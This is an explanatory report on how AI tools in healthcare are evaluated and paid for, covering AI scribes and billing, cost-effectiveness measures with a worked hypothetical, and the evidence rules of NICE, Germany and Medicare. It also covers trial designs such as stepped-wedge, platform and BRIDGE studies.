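| A doctor bills the same visit at a higher level | Earns more | Pays more | Money changes hands, with no extra care |
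| A doctor finishes notes sooner and goes home | No change | No change | The doctor gains free time |

Insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans can gain from fuller notes, at taxpayers' expense. The US government pays these private plans a fixed sum for each member, adjusted for the member's recorded diagnoses. *Policy brief* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025) explains that fuller notes can raise this payment, and that doctors share in the gain only if their contracts provide for it.

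The hospital's gain may also be temporary. In October 2025 the insurer Cigna began automatically paying for many visits billed at the two most expensive levels as if they were one level lower, unless the notes clearly supported the higher level. Advisory Board's *AI scribes can save providers time, but are the costs worth it?* puts the average difference at $50 a visit. Three or four such reductions a month would cancel the $167 gain that the JAMA study found.

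### More visits, more coding or more care

Holmgren's results suggest that about half of the extra revenue came from more visits and half from billing more for each one. According to UCSF, the 1.81 RVUs were an increase of 5.8% and the 0.80 extra visits a week were an increase of 2.8%, so billing per visit rose by about 2.9% (1.058 / 1.028 = 1.029). The split is uncertain because the interval for extra visits runs from 0.05 to 1.56 a week.

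The half that came from more visits represents more care. The other half may have come from doctors doing more in each visit, billing correctly for work they used to leave out, or billing for more than they did. Holmgren and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations. The JAMA study is not independent confirmation, because UCSF supplied nearly a third of its adopters.

*AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) reports a much larger effect from the roll-out of Abridge, another scribe, in a large academic health network. Physicians' billed work rose by about 20%, with five or six more visits and about three more high-complexity visits per physician each month. Five or six extra visits would add less than 5% to UCSF's rate of about 124 a month. Unless physicians in the Abridge network see far fewer patients, most of a 20% gain would have to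 come from higher billing per visit.

Aslim and colleagues argue that the shift to complex visits reflects care that doctors really delivered, because the scribe captures each visit more completely. This argument supports the accuracy of the bills, but a more complete record can also let a doctor bill more for the same care.

Other evidence suggests that coding did change. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* reports that the share of visits billed as high intensity rose by 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and by 7 to 12 points for established ones. The rise was measured from 2021, but the systems in the JAMA study introduced their first scribes only in June 2023, so some of it may have come before the scribes. One of Trilliant's researchers thinks doctors had previously billed too little, according to TechTarget's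 *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement*. In the stepped-wedge trial, professional coders found that diagnostic billing codes improved when practitioners used the scribe, which is consistent with that explanation.

*Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war* (Emerson, 2026) reports a Blue Cross Blue Shield study that attributes $942 million in extra costs through 2025 to AI-assisted coding. In an earlier report quoted by Axios, the same insurers said AI "may be causing a mismatch" between the care patients receive and the bills. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls such accusations unsubstantiated and attributes the trend to older patients, more chronic disease and the move of simpler care out of hospitals. Companies that make the billing tools blame the payment system, according to *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing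 companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026).

Every party to this argument has money at stake, and much of the insurers' case concerns hospital billing software in general rather than scribes. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), a more neutral observer, concludes in *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026) that the overall effect on spending is uncertain. In *Adoption of AI in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (2025), the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), which evaluates digital health products, thought higher coding likely but the effects still unknown. By October 2026 it was reporting that scribes and billing tools raise costs, according to Bruce's *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (2026). One health system had gained $1,004 per provider each month, six times the average in the JAMA study.

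Researchers could test this directly, and fairly simply, by recording a set of visits, obtaining both a scribe's note and a doctor's own note for each, and asking coders to assign a billing level to each note without knowing who wrote it. Because the care is identical, any difference in billing level must come from the documentation. To find out whether care also changes, they would need to compare tests, prescriptions, referrals and follow-up visits between randomised groups.

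### Four cents against fifteen

In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, running the language model cost an average of US$0.04 per patient. Spending on antibiotics averaged $3.71 per patient with the tool and $3.85 without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the difference was $0.15 (95% confidence interval $0.04 to $0.25).

After subtracting the model's cost, the saving is $0.11 per patient (range $0 to $0.21), or about $520 across the 4,693 patients in the AI Consult group.

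Agweyu and colleagues call this a positive signal and acknowledge that the full cost of ownership might change the conclusion. They left out the cost of building the tool into the record system, training and supporting officers, and monitoring the advice. If those items cost $20,000 a year, an invented figure, the clinics would need about 180,000 patients a year to break even at a saving of $0.11 each. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, though the investigators describe consultations with the tool as slightly longer. If an officer's time costs $3 an hour, also an invented figure, just over two extra minutes per patient would cancel the saving.

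The antibiotic result is uncertain because the investigators did not plan the analysis in advance and compared several categories of drugs, so one was more likely to differ by chance. They found no difference in how often officers prescribed antibiotics to patients with fever, and suggest that officers may have chosen cheaper drugs. If patients buy their own medicines, the 15 cents saved goes to them and not to the clinic, which spends the 4 cents.

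Cheaper antibiotics are a saving only if patients recover as well, which the trial was not designed to establish.

### Making safety a condition

A trial can make resource use its primary outcome and patient safety a condition of success. Let t be the mean staff time per patient with the tool minus the mean without it. Let d be the corresponding difference in the rate of harm, and M the margin. The trial succeeds only if it establishes both:

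time: t < 0 (the tool saves time)

safety: d < M (harm does not rise by as much as the margin)

Because both tests have to succeed, investigators can run each at the usual significance level without correcting for multiple tests. Requiring both reduces the risk of a false claim, but it also lowers the chance of confirming a true one. If the tests are independent and each has 80% power, the chance of passing both is 64%. With 90% power for each, it is 81%.

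If the investigators also want to make separate claims about safety and time, they should test safety first and test time only if the safety criterion is met. This order keeps the overall risk of a false positive at the planned level. It also prevents them from reporting a significant time saving while it is still unclear whether the tool causes harm.

Safety usually determines the size of the trial. Suppose doctors' own notes contain a clinically important error in 2% of visits, and the investigators would accept anything below 3% with a scribe. For 90% power, they need about 4,100 notes in each group before any allowance for clustering. Each scribe group in the three-group trial had about 24,000 visits, so finding enough notes would be easy, but paying someone to check thousands of them against recordings would be expensive.

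The published scribe trials did not test note quality against a margin. The three-group trial asked physicians how often they noticed clinically significant inaccuracies, and the average answer was "occasionally". Such a survey cannot count the errors that physicians overlooked, which stay in the record. The trial also reported one mild adverse event. The stepped-wedge trial rated the quality of notes and found high scores.

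If a study measures time saved but not safety, careless work can look like efficiency. In Aslim's study, physicians accepted 80% to 90% of the scribe's text without changes, and accepted more as they gained experience. The researchers interpret this as physicians learning to work with the tool, but it could equally mean that they had stopped reading closely. Either would save time, so researchers cannot tell which happened from time logs alone. Brady (2026) reports in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* that scribes' mistakes can be hard to detect and may lead to medical errors. Some products do not keep the recording or transcript, and the GAO points out that this limits independent checks of accuracy.

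Low use can dilute harm in any non-inferiority trial, including one that measures a scribe's safety. If a scribe doubles the rate of important errors from 2% to 4% but doctors use it in only 30% of visits, the overall rate rises to 2.6%, which is within a margin of one percentage point. Investigators can guard against this by asking doctors in both groups, before each visit, whether they would use the scribe if they had it, and comparing errors only in the visits for which they said yes.

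## Cost-effectiveness and the evidence payers ask for

Comparing four cents of computing with fifteen cents of antibiotics in Kenya was simple because both are amounts of money. If a tool also improves patients' health, a payer has to decide how much it is willing to spend for that improvement. Health economists have four standard measures for this.

### QALYs, ICERs, net monetary benefit and budget impact

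The usual unit of health is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which combines length of life with quality of life:

QALYs = years lived × quality weight, added up over each period of life

A year in full health has a weight of 1, and death has a weight of 0. Researchers derive the weights from questionnaires about matters such as pain and mobility. Suppose a person would live 10 more years at a weight of 0.6 after a stroke, or 12 years at 0.8 without one. Preventing the stroke gains 3.6 QALYs (9.6 − 6). If a drug prevents a stroke in one of every 18 people who take it, the average gain is 0.2 QALYs per person. (Analysts normally also discount future costs and health, often by about 3% a year. The examples here leave that out.)

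The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER) is the price of each extra QALY:

ICER = (cost with the tool − cost with the comparator) ÷ (QALYs with the tool − QALYs with the comparator)

A payer compares the ICER with a threshold, the most it will normally spend to gain one QALY. If a tool costs less and gives more health than the comparator, economists say it dominates the comparator, and no ratio is needed. A negative ICER is ambiguous because a tool that saves £1,000 and gains 0.1 QALYs has the same ICER, −£10,000 per QALY, as one that costs £1,000 more and loses 0.1 QALYs.

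Net monetary benefit avoids this problem by converting the health gain into money at the threshold:

net monetary benefit = (threshold × QALYs gained) − extra cost

A positive result means the tool is worth its cost at that threshold.

Budget impact is the change in what a payer spends each year, for everyone who would use the tool:

budget impact = yearly spending with the tool − yearly spending without it

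It leaves health out entirely. A tool can be good value and still cost more in its first year than a payer can find.

### One invented tool, four answers

In a hypothetical example, software searches heart tracings already on file at general practices for a condition that causes strokes. The comparator is current practice, in which the people it would find remain undiagnosed. The software checks 100,000 people at £12 each, and 1,000 of them have the condition. On a retrospective test set of stored tracings, its sensitivity was 90% and its specificity 95%. Doctors follow up 80% of alerts with a £100 test that is always right. Each patient they then treat gains 0.2 QALYs and costs an extra £1,000 over a lifetime, net of savings from avoided strokes. For the budget impact calculation, treatment costs £150 per patient in the first year, and 5 million people are eligible.

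The first column of results uses these assumptions. Each of the other two changes one of them.

| Per 100,000 people, unless stated | Original assumptions | Sensitivity is 70%, not 90% | Doctors act on 40% of alerts, not 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory tests | 4,680 | 4,520 | 2,340 |
| Patients treated | 720 | 560 | 360 |
| Extra lifetime cost | £2,388,000 | £2,212,000 | £1,794,000 |
| QALYs gained | 144 | 112 | 72 |
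| ICER | £16,583 | £19,750 | £24,917 |
| Net monetary benefit at £20,000 per QALY | +£492,000 | +£28,000 | −£354,000 |
| First-year budget impact, 5 million people | £88.8 million | £86.8 million | £74.4 million |

When doctors act on half as many alerts, the health gain and the costs of testing and treatment all fall by half, but the software fee stays at £1.2 million. The fee per QALY therefore rises from £8,333 (over 144 QALYs) to £16,667 (over 72 QALYs). Lower sensitivity raises the ICER less, but only because the example assumes a smaller drop. If doctors act on fewer alerts and sensitivity is also lower, the ICER is £30,464.

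The budget impact moves in the opposite direction. It is lowest when doctors ignore most of the tool's alerts, so a finance director who saw only the last row would prefer the worst version of the programme.

Analysts can also calculate the switching value, which is the value of an input at which the decision changes. At a threshold of £20,000 per QALY, this tool is worth buying only if doctors act on at least 57% of alerts. In the Kenyan trial, clinical officers fully followed 19.5% of the most serious alerts. A company that has measured only accuracy has no evidence on whether doctors will act on enough alerts to make its tool worth buying.

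### How most economic studies of AI are built

Most economic studies of AI resemble this example. The analysts take sensitivity and specificity from an accuracy study, treatment effects from older trials and prices from public lists, and combine them in a model. A decision tree lays out the possible test results and what follows each one. A Markov model then moves simulated patients between states such as "well", "after a stroke" and "dead", year by year, using fixed probabilities. Few of these studies measure the costs and health of real patients with and without the tool.

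Economic models are useful because strokes and cancers may occur decades after a screening test, and no trial can run that long. Even after 44 randomised trials of colonoscopy software, economists have no data on later cancers or deaths. York Health Economics Consortium's *Publications* lists a November 2026 study of one such product, GI Genius, that simulates individual patients in England.

*Systematic review of cost effectiveness and budget impact of artificial intelligence* (El Arab and Al Moosa, 2025) included 19 studies from 2020 to 2024, out of 312 records screened. About 79% relied on decision models. The studies of real patients were mostly small or not randomised. One compared the cost of grading retinal photographs for 33 women at a single screening event in Norway. Another reported that an AI medication service saved a Californian health plan $14 million a year, but members who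 used the service may have differed from those who did not.

The reviewers list each study's main result but do not count the favourable ones. One of the 19 is a conceptual framework with no result. Sixteen of the other 18 found that AI saved money or was good value. One found that glaucoma screening in rural China reduced blindness by a third at extra cost. The last found that AI saved money in detecting skin cancer and tooth decay, but that for diabetic eye disease in Brazil it cost more and produced similar QALYs. El Arab and Al Moosa describe the Brazilian result as cost-effective, which is hard to reconcile with so little gain in health.

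These consistent results are less persuasive because many of the studies left out the costs of initial infrastructure, connecting the software to existing systems, and maintenance. Only four included indirect costs such as lost productivity, and few broke the results down by patient group. El Arab and Al Moosa conclude that the reported benefits may be overstated. In the invented example, an extra £5 per person for integration and upkeep would raise the ICER from £16,583 to £20,056.

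They also argue that models with fixed probabilities exaggerate the benefit because AI systems improve as they learn, but this seems to get the direction of the error wrong. If a tool gets better with use, a model that holds its accuracy constant will underestimate its benefit. The model will overestimate the benefit only if the tool's performance gets worse after installation, for instance because the new hospital's patients differ from those in the test set.

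The studies did well on quality checklists, scoring 21 to 27 out of 28 on one for reporting. A high score means that the analysts stated their assumptions clearly, but doctors may still act on the alerts less often than the analysts assumed.

The review's example of screening for atrial fibrillation shows both the strength and the weakness of this kind of evidence. The study modelled software that uses primary care records to identify people aged 50 or over who are likely to have the arrhythmia without knowing it. The software needed fewer tests than screening everyone above a certain age or checking people when they happened to visit. It cost £4,847 to £5,544 per QALY gained.

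The model has to assume how much blood thinners help people diagnosed through screening, which is as uncertain here as it is for smartwatches. But the ICER is low enough to leave plenty of room for error. If the health gain were a quarter as large and the costs stayed the same, the ICER would be about £19,400 to £22,200, still around the level the NHS usually accepts. In practice it would be somewhat higher, because preventing fewer strokes would also reduce the savings. A separate budget analysis of a similar tool, for people aged 65 or over, projected that it would save the NHS and social care about £80 million over three years. The two results are compatible because they concern different age groups, comparators and periods.

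### What payers require

Payers differ in how much of this chain they want a company to prove. The table compares NICE's two main routes for medical technology with Germany's scheme for health apps and two ways Medicare, the US public insurer for older and some disabled people, pays for new technology.

| Payer and route | Comparator | Outcome | Resource data | Provisional payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
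| NICE, routine use | Established NHS care, which may be no test at all | QALYs, or at least equivalent clinical benefit | Units such as bed days, multiplied by NHS prices | Only in exceptional cases |
| NICE, early use | As above | Surrogates can be enough | A simplified model can be enough | Yes, normally for up to three years |
| Germany, health apps | Care without the app, or with a comparable one | Medical benefit, or better care processes for patients | None for listing | Yes, for one year, with a possible second |
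| Medicare, hospital add-on payment | Existing treatments or tests | Substantial clinical improvement, with exceptions | Evidence that the normal payment is too low | The payment itself is temporary |
| Medicare, ACCESS model | No separate group | Health targets for enrolled patients | None | Part of the payment depends on results |

### NICE

NICE's evidence standards framework for digital health contains 21 standards. According to NICE's *Evidence standards tables*, standard 14 calls for evidence that the product is effective and applies only to tier C, which covers products that diagnose, treat or guide care. Standard 15 applies to every product and calls for real-world evidence that the claimed benefits can be achieved in practice. Standard 18 adds a cost-effectiveness analysis for products with higher financial risk. An AI scribe that only saves time could therefore fall outside standard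 14, but standard 15 would still apply. The framework helps NHS buyers decide what evidence to ask for, but NICE does not make it compulsory.

NICE's own assessments carry more weight. In its HealthTech programme manual, NICE (2025) accepts that trials of diagnostic tests are uncommon. When no study has measured final outcomes directly, analysts should combine data from separate studies to link the test result to the treatment decision and the decision to the patient's health, and justify each link. A company with only accuracy figures can still enter this process, but the share of alerts that doctors act on becomes an explicit assumption that the committee can question.

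The standard for surrogates is fairly low. A biologically plausible link between the surrogate and the final outcome can be enough, although better evidence gives the committee more confidence. By that standard, an analyst could use the adenoma detection rate in a model of colonoscopy software.

For a tool that should save work without changing patients' health, NICE can compare costs alone. The committee then needs "enough certainty" that the technology is at least as good clinically as its comparator, which a non-inferiority trial is the natural way to show. A tool may also produce slightly worse health outcomes at a much lower cost, and NICE judges this with the same threshold. Software that saved £500,000 and lost 10 QALYs would save £50,000 per QALY lost, which could be acceptable because the NHS can usually buy a QALY elsewhere for less.

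NICE now has two cost-effectiveness thresholds. Under the HealthTech manual, it generally considers a technology cost-effective if its ICER is below £20,000 per QALY. Above £20,000, and especially above £30,000, the committee needs an increasingly strong case. A higher range of £25,000 to £35,000 took effect on 1 April 2026, according to *NICE committee decisions and reasoning around acceptable ICERs*. NICE says this range applies only to technology appraisals, the programme it uses mainly for medicines. It has proposed extending the range to all its guidance, but the government decides whether that happens.

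A few AI tools will still qualify for the higher range. In February 2026, NICE announced the first two topics for the National HealthTech Access Programme, one of which is AI that examines tissue samples for prostate and breast cancer. NICE will assess these tools through technology appraisal, and the NHS will have to fund those that pass. The difference matters for borderline products such as the hypothetical tool whose users act on 40% of alerts. Its ICER of £24,917 is just inside the limit for an appraisal but would need special justification under the HealthTech manual.

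Products with less evidence can go through early-use guidance, formerly called early value assessment. NICE's *Early-use HealthTech guidance assessments* requires only "plausible potential" to meet an important need and offer value for money. The NHS can then pay for the technology from its core budget while the company collects further evidence. That evidence should normally answer the main questions within three years, though the draft guidance on colonoscopy software allowed four.

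### CaRi-Heart: from research only to NHS use

CaRi-Heart is an AI tool that looks for inflammation of the heart's arteries on CT scans. In its 2023 early assessment, NICE restricted the tool to research and asked for evidence on how patients' outcomes would change, how doctors would use the results, what the tool would cost the NHS and how well it predicted risk in British patients.

On 2 December 2026, NICE recommended CaRi-Heart for everyone in England who has a heart CT scan after chest pain. NIHR Oxford BRC's *Groundbreaking AI technology that predicts heart attack risk approved for NHS use* reports that the tool could prevent 12% of cardiac deaths and 11% of heart attacks among people who have the scan. Both figures come from modelling by the Oxford team behind the technology. PR Newswire's *New study CaRi-Heart technology highly cost effective in the NHS* gives an ICER of £1,371 to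 £3,244 per QALY, from a simulation of 5,000 patients.

The team also has data from an NHS pilot with more than 1,600 participants. Doctors started a statin or raised the dose in about half of them after the tool reclassified their risk. This suggests that doctors act on the output, which was an important link in the invented example. But a prescription is a process measure, and the pilot figure does not show how many of these patients would have received the same drugs after an ordinary scan report, or how many will avoid a heart attack. As with atrial fibrillation, the ICER is low enough that the tool could remain good value even if the model is much too optimistic. But if the ICER were ten times as high as estimated, the tool would cost £13,710 per QALY using the lower estimate and £32,440 using the upper one.

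### Germany's scheme for health apps

Germany's Digital Healthcare Act of 2019 lets doctors prescribe certain health apps and requires statutory insurers to pay for them. It covers apps that patients use, alone or with a clinician, so an app that delivers therapy for depression may qualify, but software that reads scans for a radiologist does not.

For a permanent place on the list, the manufacturer has to submit a comparative study showing that patients do better with the app than without it. The benefit can be medical, such as fewer symptoms or a better quality of life, or an improvement in care that matters to patients, such as easier access or more reliable use of their treatment. This rule is stricter than NICE's because the manufacturer can't rely on a chain of assumptions to get from accuracy to patient benefit. It is more lenient on cost, since the manufacturer does not have to show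 that the app is good value, which insurers consider later when they negotiate the price.

The choice of comparator weakens the requirement. The control group must reflect ordinary care, but for many patients ordinary care means waiting for treatment. An app that beats a waiting list may still be much worse than a therapist. Participants also know whether they have the app, which can influence how they rate their symptoms.

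A company that has not finished its study can apply for a 12-month provisional listing if it presents preliminary data and a plan for the study. The regulator can extend the listing by up to another 12 months. Insurers pay during this time, initially at a price that the company sets within limits.

### Medicare

US law prevents Medicare from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what to cover. Instead, a service has to be "reasonable and necessary". The evidence a company needs depends largely on how it wants to be paid.

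Some AI tools have their own billing code, so that a doctor can charge for each use. Jain, Cheatham and colleagues (2024), in *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets*, found little consistency in the prices. For one code, covering AI screening for diabetic eye disease, private insurers paid about 2.8 times as much as public ones. Few tools earn much this way. Of more than 500 devices that the FDA had cleared, only two had more than 10,000 paid claims over four years. Payment per use also rewards volume, so it can encourage unnecessary screening. (One of the two lead authors worked for a venture capital firm, which gives him an interest in how AI companies get paid, though the article is critical of their pricing.)

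Medicare can pay hospitals a temporary add-on when a new technology costs more than the fixed fee for the admission allows for. The applicant normally has to show a substantial clinical improvement over existing options, but Medicare has waived this requirement for devices that the FDA designates as breakthroughs. In 2020, Viz.ai's stroke software became the first AI product to receive an add-on payment, worth up to $1,040 per patient. The company argued mainly that the software sped up treatment. This is a process measure, but there is strong evidence that faster stroke treatment improves patient outcomes. Transitional Coverage for Emerging Technologies, another Medicare scheme, was designed to cover a small number of breakthrough devices while their makers gather evidence. Jain and colleagues doubt that either mechanism can keep up with the growth in AI tools.

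Medicare's clearest attempt to link payment to outcomes is the ACCESS model, a ten-year experiment announced in December 2025 and due to start in July 2026. Organisations that use technology to manage chronic conditions, such as high blood pressure or depression, receive regular payments, but earn the full amount only if enough of their patients reach set health targets. The FDA's TEMPO pilot accompanies this model.

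Paying for results is a clear advance on paying for each use of a program, but without a comparison group, Medicare could pay for improvements that the technology did not cause. People often join a program when their blood pressure is unusually high, and it would tend to fall by the next reading even without treatment. Most of the physical targets, such as lower blood pressure, are also surrogates for patient outcomes.

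Private pay-for-performance contracts can tie payment to results that have little to do with patients. Jain and colleagues describe some contracts that give a company a share of the money a hospital saves by reducing readmissions, which is relevant to patients, and others that give it a share of the extra revenue from more complete billing codes, which is much less so.

### The case for and against paying provisionally

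Supporters of provisional payment can point out that some of the evidence payers want does not exist until hospitals use the tool. For example, researchers cannot use stored scans to measure how many alerts busy doctors will act on. Early payment also gives a small company income while it runs its study, and patients do not have to wait years for a tool that may help them.

The invented screening tool shows how valuable this can be. Suppose it is equally likely that doctors will act on 80% of alerts or on 40%. If the NHS offered the tool to all 5 million people at once, the net monetary benefit would be £24.6 million in the good case and −£17.7 million in the bad one, or £3.45 million on average. If it began with 500,000 people and continued only in the good case, it would risk no more than £1.77 million, and the average would rise to about £11.4 million. (This leaves out the cost of the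 study and the delay for everyone else.)

The whole advantage comes from being able to stop. If the NHS carried on regardless of the result, the average would fall back to £3.45 million. But stopping is hard in practice. By the time the results arrive, a hospital may have signed a long contract, connected the software to its records and reorganised its staff around it. A screening programme that has let half its radiologists go cannot easily return to double reading. Patients and doctors who like a tool will also object to losing it, even if the evidence is inconclusive.

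Companies also have mixed incentives. Once payment has started, a study can at best confirm it and could end it if the results are poor, so a company may prefer a slow or vague study. And if every hospital adopts the tool at the same time, researchers have no comparable group without it.

NICE tries to limit these risks. If adoption involves large costs that the NHS could not recover, the committee needs more confidence in the technology before recommending early use. Hospitals should use it only while the planned evidence is being collected. NICE checks on companies after six months, after a year and then annually, and can withdraw a recommendation if a company is not producing the evidence or if the evidence will not answer the essential questions. It also tells buyers to consider, when negotiating contracts, that the recommendation may change. Companies must fund the studies themselves,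 which protects the NHS budget but may favour large firms over small ones.

These safeguards make it easier to end payment when a company fails to do its study. They help less when a finished study's confidence interval includes both a worthwhile benefit and no benefit. A payer can prepare for that outcome by stating at the start what result would justify continued payment, just as investigators fix a margin before a non-inferiority trial.

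## Study designs for tools that differ by site and change over time

A payer can state in advance what result it wants, but the study still has to finish while hospitals are using the software. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* that conventional randomised trials often take too long. A trial can take several years from design to publication, and by then the company may have replaced the model. The result also may not hold at other hospitals. Researchers have proposed several faster or cheaper designs to address these problems.

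### Randomising patients, clinicians or clinics

In the simplest design, a computer randomly determines for each patient whether staff see the tool's output. This design assumes that one patient's care does not affect another's. The assumption fails if a doctor learns something from the tool and applies it to patients in the control group, which trialists call contamination.

Contamination hides real benefits. Suppose an alert would cut deaths from 10% to 8%, but doctors carry half of that improvement over to the control group, whose death rate falls to 9%. The trial then needs about 12,200 patients in each group instead of 3,200 to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Contamination also makes a harmful tool more likely to pass a non-inferiority trial.

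Investigators can randomise clinicians, as in the Kenyan trial, so that no doctor treats some patients with the tool and others without it. But colleagues still talk to each other and share patients. Randomising whole clinics or hospitals separates the groups further, though not always completely. *Re-Purposing the Ordering of Routine Laboratory Tests in Hospitalized Medical Patients (RePORT)*, the protocol of a Canadian trial that randomises hospitals, warns of contamination because some doctors and trainees work in more than one hospital.

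Randomising larger units also reduces statistical power. With the design effect of 1.5 assumed in the Kenyan study, a trial needs 50% more patients than one that randomises individuals. Contamination would have to reduce the effect by about 18% to require the same increase. A trial that randomises individuals can therefore need fewer patients to detect a benefit even with some contamination, though it will underestimate its size.

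### Stepped-wedge roll-outs

Sometimes staff cannot safely work with a tool that is on for one patient and off for the next. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* describes a trial of stroke software at four centres in the Houston area. Because stroke treatment involves many people and very fast decisions, the investigators feared that uncertainty about whether an alert would arrive could harm patients. They also noted that the software already had FDA clearance. Clearance on limited evidence can therefore later become an argument against withholding a tool from a control group.

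In a stepped-wedge trial, all the hospitals start without the tool, then switch to it one after another, in random order, until every hospital has it. *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* explains that this is more efficient than an ordinary cluster trial because each hospital also serves as its own comparison. If managers chose the order, the keenest or best-staffed hospitals might go first. Hargreaves, Prost and colleagues (2015) stress in *How important is randomisation in a stepped wedge trial?* that randomisation removes this systematic bias. Randomisation works less well with few hospitals. Four hospitals can switch in only 24 orders, so an unlucky order is quite possible.

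The design's main weakness is that patients treated with the tool are, on average, treated later in the study than patients treated without it. In this invented example, four hospitals start using the tool one at a time. The tool has no effect on deaths, but deaths fall at all four hospitals because care is improving.

| Period | Death rate in every hospital | Hospitals without the tool | Hospitals with the tool |
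|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 9.5% | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 9.0% | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 8.5% | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 8.0% | 0 | 4 |

If each hospital treats the same number of patients in each period, the death rate is 9.5% without the tool and 8.5% with it. The analyst would report one life saved per 100 patients, although hospitals with and without the tool had identical death rates in every period. Nickless, Voysey and Yu (2015) warn of this error in *Mixed effects approach to the analysis of the stepped wedge cluster randomised trial*. The remedy is a statistical model that includes calendar time, but most such models assume the trend is the same in every hospital.

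That assumption can fail. *Impact of a prospective feedback loop aimed at reducing non-beneficial treatments* reports a stepped-wedge trial in three Australian hospitals that began during the COVID-19 pandemic. Some of the hospitals discharged patients early to prepare for a surge, which may have shortened stays in the usual-care phase and hidden a benefit. Staff may also start using a popular tool before their official start date, or need weeks to learn it. *Appropriate medication use in Dutch terminal care*, the protocol for a trial of decision-support software, includes transition phases to allow for this learning period.

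Investigators can also keep some clinics without the tool throughout, as *Time course and heterogeneity of treatment effect* did in a study of psychiatric care, so that any trend over time affects both groups at once. SCREEN, a trial of a sepsis alert, runs the alert silently on wards that have not switched yet. According to its *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial*, investigators can then limit the comparison to patients who triggered an alert, whether or not staff saw it.

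### Trials inside the health record

Much of a trial's cost comes from finding patients and following them up, some of which a hospital's record system already does. Jin, Noseworthy and Yao (2024), in *Assessing Artificial Intelligence Solution Effectiveness*, recommend pragmatic trials, which test a tool in ordinary practice and can use data from routine records. They caution that this often moves costs from the research budget to the clinic, because nurses and doctors take on work that research staff would have done. Relying on routine records also limits the choice of outcome. Hospitals may record causes of death differently, so investigators often have to count deaths from any cause, which a tool is less likely to change.

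An A/B test is a short embedded trial that technology companies use to compare two versions of a web page. *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support* (Austrian, Mendoza and colleagues, 2021) describes how NYU Langone Health in New York adapted the method to alerts. *Data‐Driven Implementation Trials* gives the results for a flu vaccination reminder. The record system randomised patients to the existing alert or a reworded one, and the rewording barely changed how often alerts appeared. The team then removed the button for dismissing the alert and suppressed the alert in procedural areas. Alerts fell from 23.1 to 7.3 per patient per day, and doctors ordered just as many vaccinations.

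This test could be quick because a vaccination order follows an alert within hours or days. A trial that measures deaths would take longer, even with randomisation inside the record, because deaths are uncommon. A hospital that flags 500 patients a month would need about 13 months to detect a fall in deaths from 10% to 8%. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* suggests that A/B tests suit acute care, where length of stay, readmission and transfer to intensive care are known soon. A comparison of two alerts also cannot show whether patients would do equally well with no alert.

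### Platform trials

A platform trial has one master protocol under which investigators can add and remove treatments. *Platform trials* distinguishes this design from an adaptive trial, which changes its conduct as data arrive, usually by rules fixed in advance. An adaptive platform trial does both, so it could compare usual care with two sepsis alerts, drop one that is clearly failing, and add a new version the following year.

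Platform trials save resources by sharing infrastructure and a control group. Ferreyro, Patino and Ferreira (2026) point out in *Adaptive platform trials* that separate trials duplicate infrastructure and compete for the same patients. Three two-group trials with 1,000 patients in each group need 6,000 patients, whereas a platform that tests the same three interventions against one shared control group needs 4,000.

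That arithmetic holds only if all three tools are tested at the same time. If a new version is added in the third year, comparing it with control patients from the first year brings back the time-trend problem, so the fairest comparison uses only control patients who enrolled while it was being tested. A platform also takes time and money to set up, so it makes more sense for a network of hospitals that expects to test many tools than for a company with one product.

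### Reusing patients from an earlier trial

*Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called BRIDGE for models that flag patients as high-risk for further testing or treatment. Investigators run the new version of a model on the stored data of patients from an old trial. If the old and new versions both flag a patient, that patient's care should have been the same under either, so the old result can count towards the new trial. Investigators then recruit only patients whom the new version alone flags.

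Let c be the share of the new version's high-risk patients whom the old version also flagged. The benefit of treating the patients whom the new version flags is a weighted average:

benefit = c × (benefit in patients both versions flag) + (1 − c) × (benefit in patients only the new version flags)

If the old and new trials would be the same size, randomise patients in the same ratio and have the same overlap in both directions, the number of new patients is:

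new patients = (1 − c) × patients needed without reuse

One simulation modelled a trial of Mirai, a model that predicts breast cancer from mammograms, in which high-risk women would receive either an extra MRI scan or ordinary screening. An ordinary trial would need 20,392 women. An older model, ImgOnly DL, flagged 46.6% of the women in Mirai's top 5%, so a completed trial of that model would supply 9,503 of them, leaving 10,889 to recruit. Avoiding 1,901 MRI scans at $1,500 each would save about $2.85 million.

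The saving depends on the overlap, which varied widely:

| Field | Older model | Newer model | Trained to predict the same thing? | Overlap in the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | ImgOnly DL | Mirai | Yes | 46.6% |
| Breast cancer | AI-Density | Mirai | No | 2.5% |
| Heart disease | ResNet | S4-ECG | Yes | 49.6% |
| Heart disease | SEER | S4-ECG | No | 14.2% |
| Sepsis | GRU-Dynamic | GRU-Full | Yes | 64.8% |
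| Sepsis | LSTM-Full | GRU-Full | Yes | 52.3% |

The researchers trained the sepsis models themselves, so updates to commercial products may overlap more or less than these.

BRIDGE would reduce a trial's cost more than its length. The 10,889 new women make up only 2.7% of those screened, so Mirai would still have to assess about 408,000 mammograms to find them, as many as in an ordinary trial. If the supply of eligible women limits recruitment, recruitment would take just as long. Measuring the outcome, advanced cancer within three years, would also take as long.

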